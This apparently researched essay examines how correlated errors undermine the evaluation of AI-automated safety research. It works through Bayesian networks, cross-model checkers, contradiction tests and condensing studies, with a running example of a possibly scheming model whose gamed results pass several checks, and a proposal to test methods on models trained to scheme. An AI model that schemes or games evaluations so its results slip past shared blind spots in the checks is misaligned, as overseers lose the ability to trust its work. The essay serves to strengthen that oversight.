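Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which may hide joint failures because some model will usually guess correctly. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions in two formats. The models all got ten of the questions wrong when they had to write their own answers, but there was no question they all got wrong as multiple choice. Research is more like writing an answer than choosing one, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often AIs doing research would all be wrong.

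### Whether human research is any better

Human researchers also share training, data and fashionable ideas. Broomell and Budescu cite an average correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of 13 *Time* magazine staff, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. We can't use these figures in the 1/*ρ* limit, though, because they are correlations between forecasts rather than errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

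In Kohli's direct comparison, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the study treated whatever most of its 100 people chose as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. Kohli also simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from those 100 people, so the panels leave out other links between real colleagues.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has correlated errors, and claim only that AI research may have more. Agents with the same weights add a new source of correlation, and having more papers makes hidden links harder to find. The claim seems likely, but Kohli's comparison supports it only weakly. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that science usually corrects shared mistakes through later results. For example, physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, and gave up the idea after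 experiments and a new theory contradicted it. But a developer that releases a dangerous model may not have time to correct its mistake.

### Mapping the links between studies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from the engineers who write safety cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain claim, a table of probabilities for each node, and an arrow from each claim to those that depend on it. For the ten papers, one node would represent whether the model is scheming and another whether the shared theory is right, with arrows from both to each of the ten results.

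The network makes the calculation manageable. A complete description of ten yes-or-no results needs 1,023 probabilities if the model is scheming and another 1,023 if it isn't. The network needs only 42: four for each paper, one for the theory and one for scheming. This reduction depends on assuming that the papers have no other links, so an evaluator can still be misled by a shared assumption that nobody included in the network.

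Real evidence can also be too complex for likelihood ratios. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) describes how analysts derived ratios for seven witnesses in the murder case against Sacco and Vanzetti. One would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco, while four defence witnesses said that Sacco was not the gunman. Other evidence bore on the witnesses' credibility. The analysts found some accounts of the evidence far too complex to treat this way.

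Someone also has to estimate how strongly the studies are related. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation gave less variable answers than other methods, and training and experience helped somewhat. These results are encouraging for pairs of studies, but less so for links that exist only among three or more.

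A network may be most useful for showing which new test would help most. In the running example with a 25% flaw, nearly every gamed result that passes all four checks has the flaw. A fifth check of the same kind would lower the ratio from 2.6 to 2.4. A test for the flaw itself, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would raise the ratio to 12 if the test found no flaw.

### Choosing checks that fail differently

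Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this approach on 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

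The reason is that two checkers can accept the same false claim by coincidence as well as through correlation. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, then:

share that both accept = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering *p* to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60.

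Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. On three datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors.

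Safety researchers could do something roughly equivalent by applying all ten methods to models deliberately trained to scheme. If such a model passed all ten, the methods would share a flaw. This test measures joint failure directly, which pairwise correlations cannot do. However, researchers would need to test about 300 such models without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1%. Models trained to scheme may also differ from one that learned to scheme by itself.

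### Condensing many studies into a few

Fewer studies have fewer possible links between them. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents periodically produce a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. If an agent instead picked the most important existing papers, the assessment would depend on that agent's judgement.

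Condensing the ten papers would give human reviewers much less to read and might make a shared assumption easier to notice. But the condensation's score depends on how closely it agrees with the papers, whether or not they are right. If all ten rely on a false theory, an accurate condensation will too, and its likelihood ratio should be no higher than theirs.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

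Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic, because some safety research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds: work that improves a clear metric, ordinary science with testable predictions, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking about it. Developers could automate the testable work first and use it to improve their methods for evaluating the conceptual work.

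This avoids part of the problem, since a later experiment can expose an error that many studies share. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even tasks that look clear-cut require judgements, such as which behaviours to test a model for. Somebody also has to decide what the measurements imply about safety, and a hundred accurate results could all depend on that one decision.

More papers, or more accurate ones, can't raise the combined ratio much above 20 while there is a 5% chance that the theory all ten papers assume is wrong. Experiments that reduced that chance to 1% would raise the ratio to about 100, so agents would do better to test the theory than to write another paper that assumes it.
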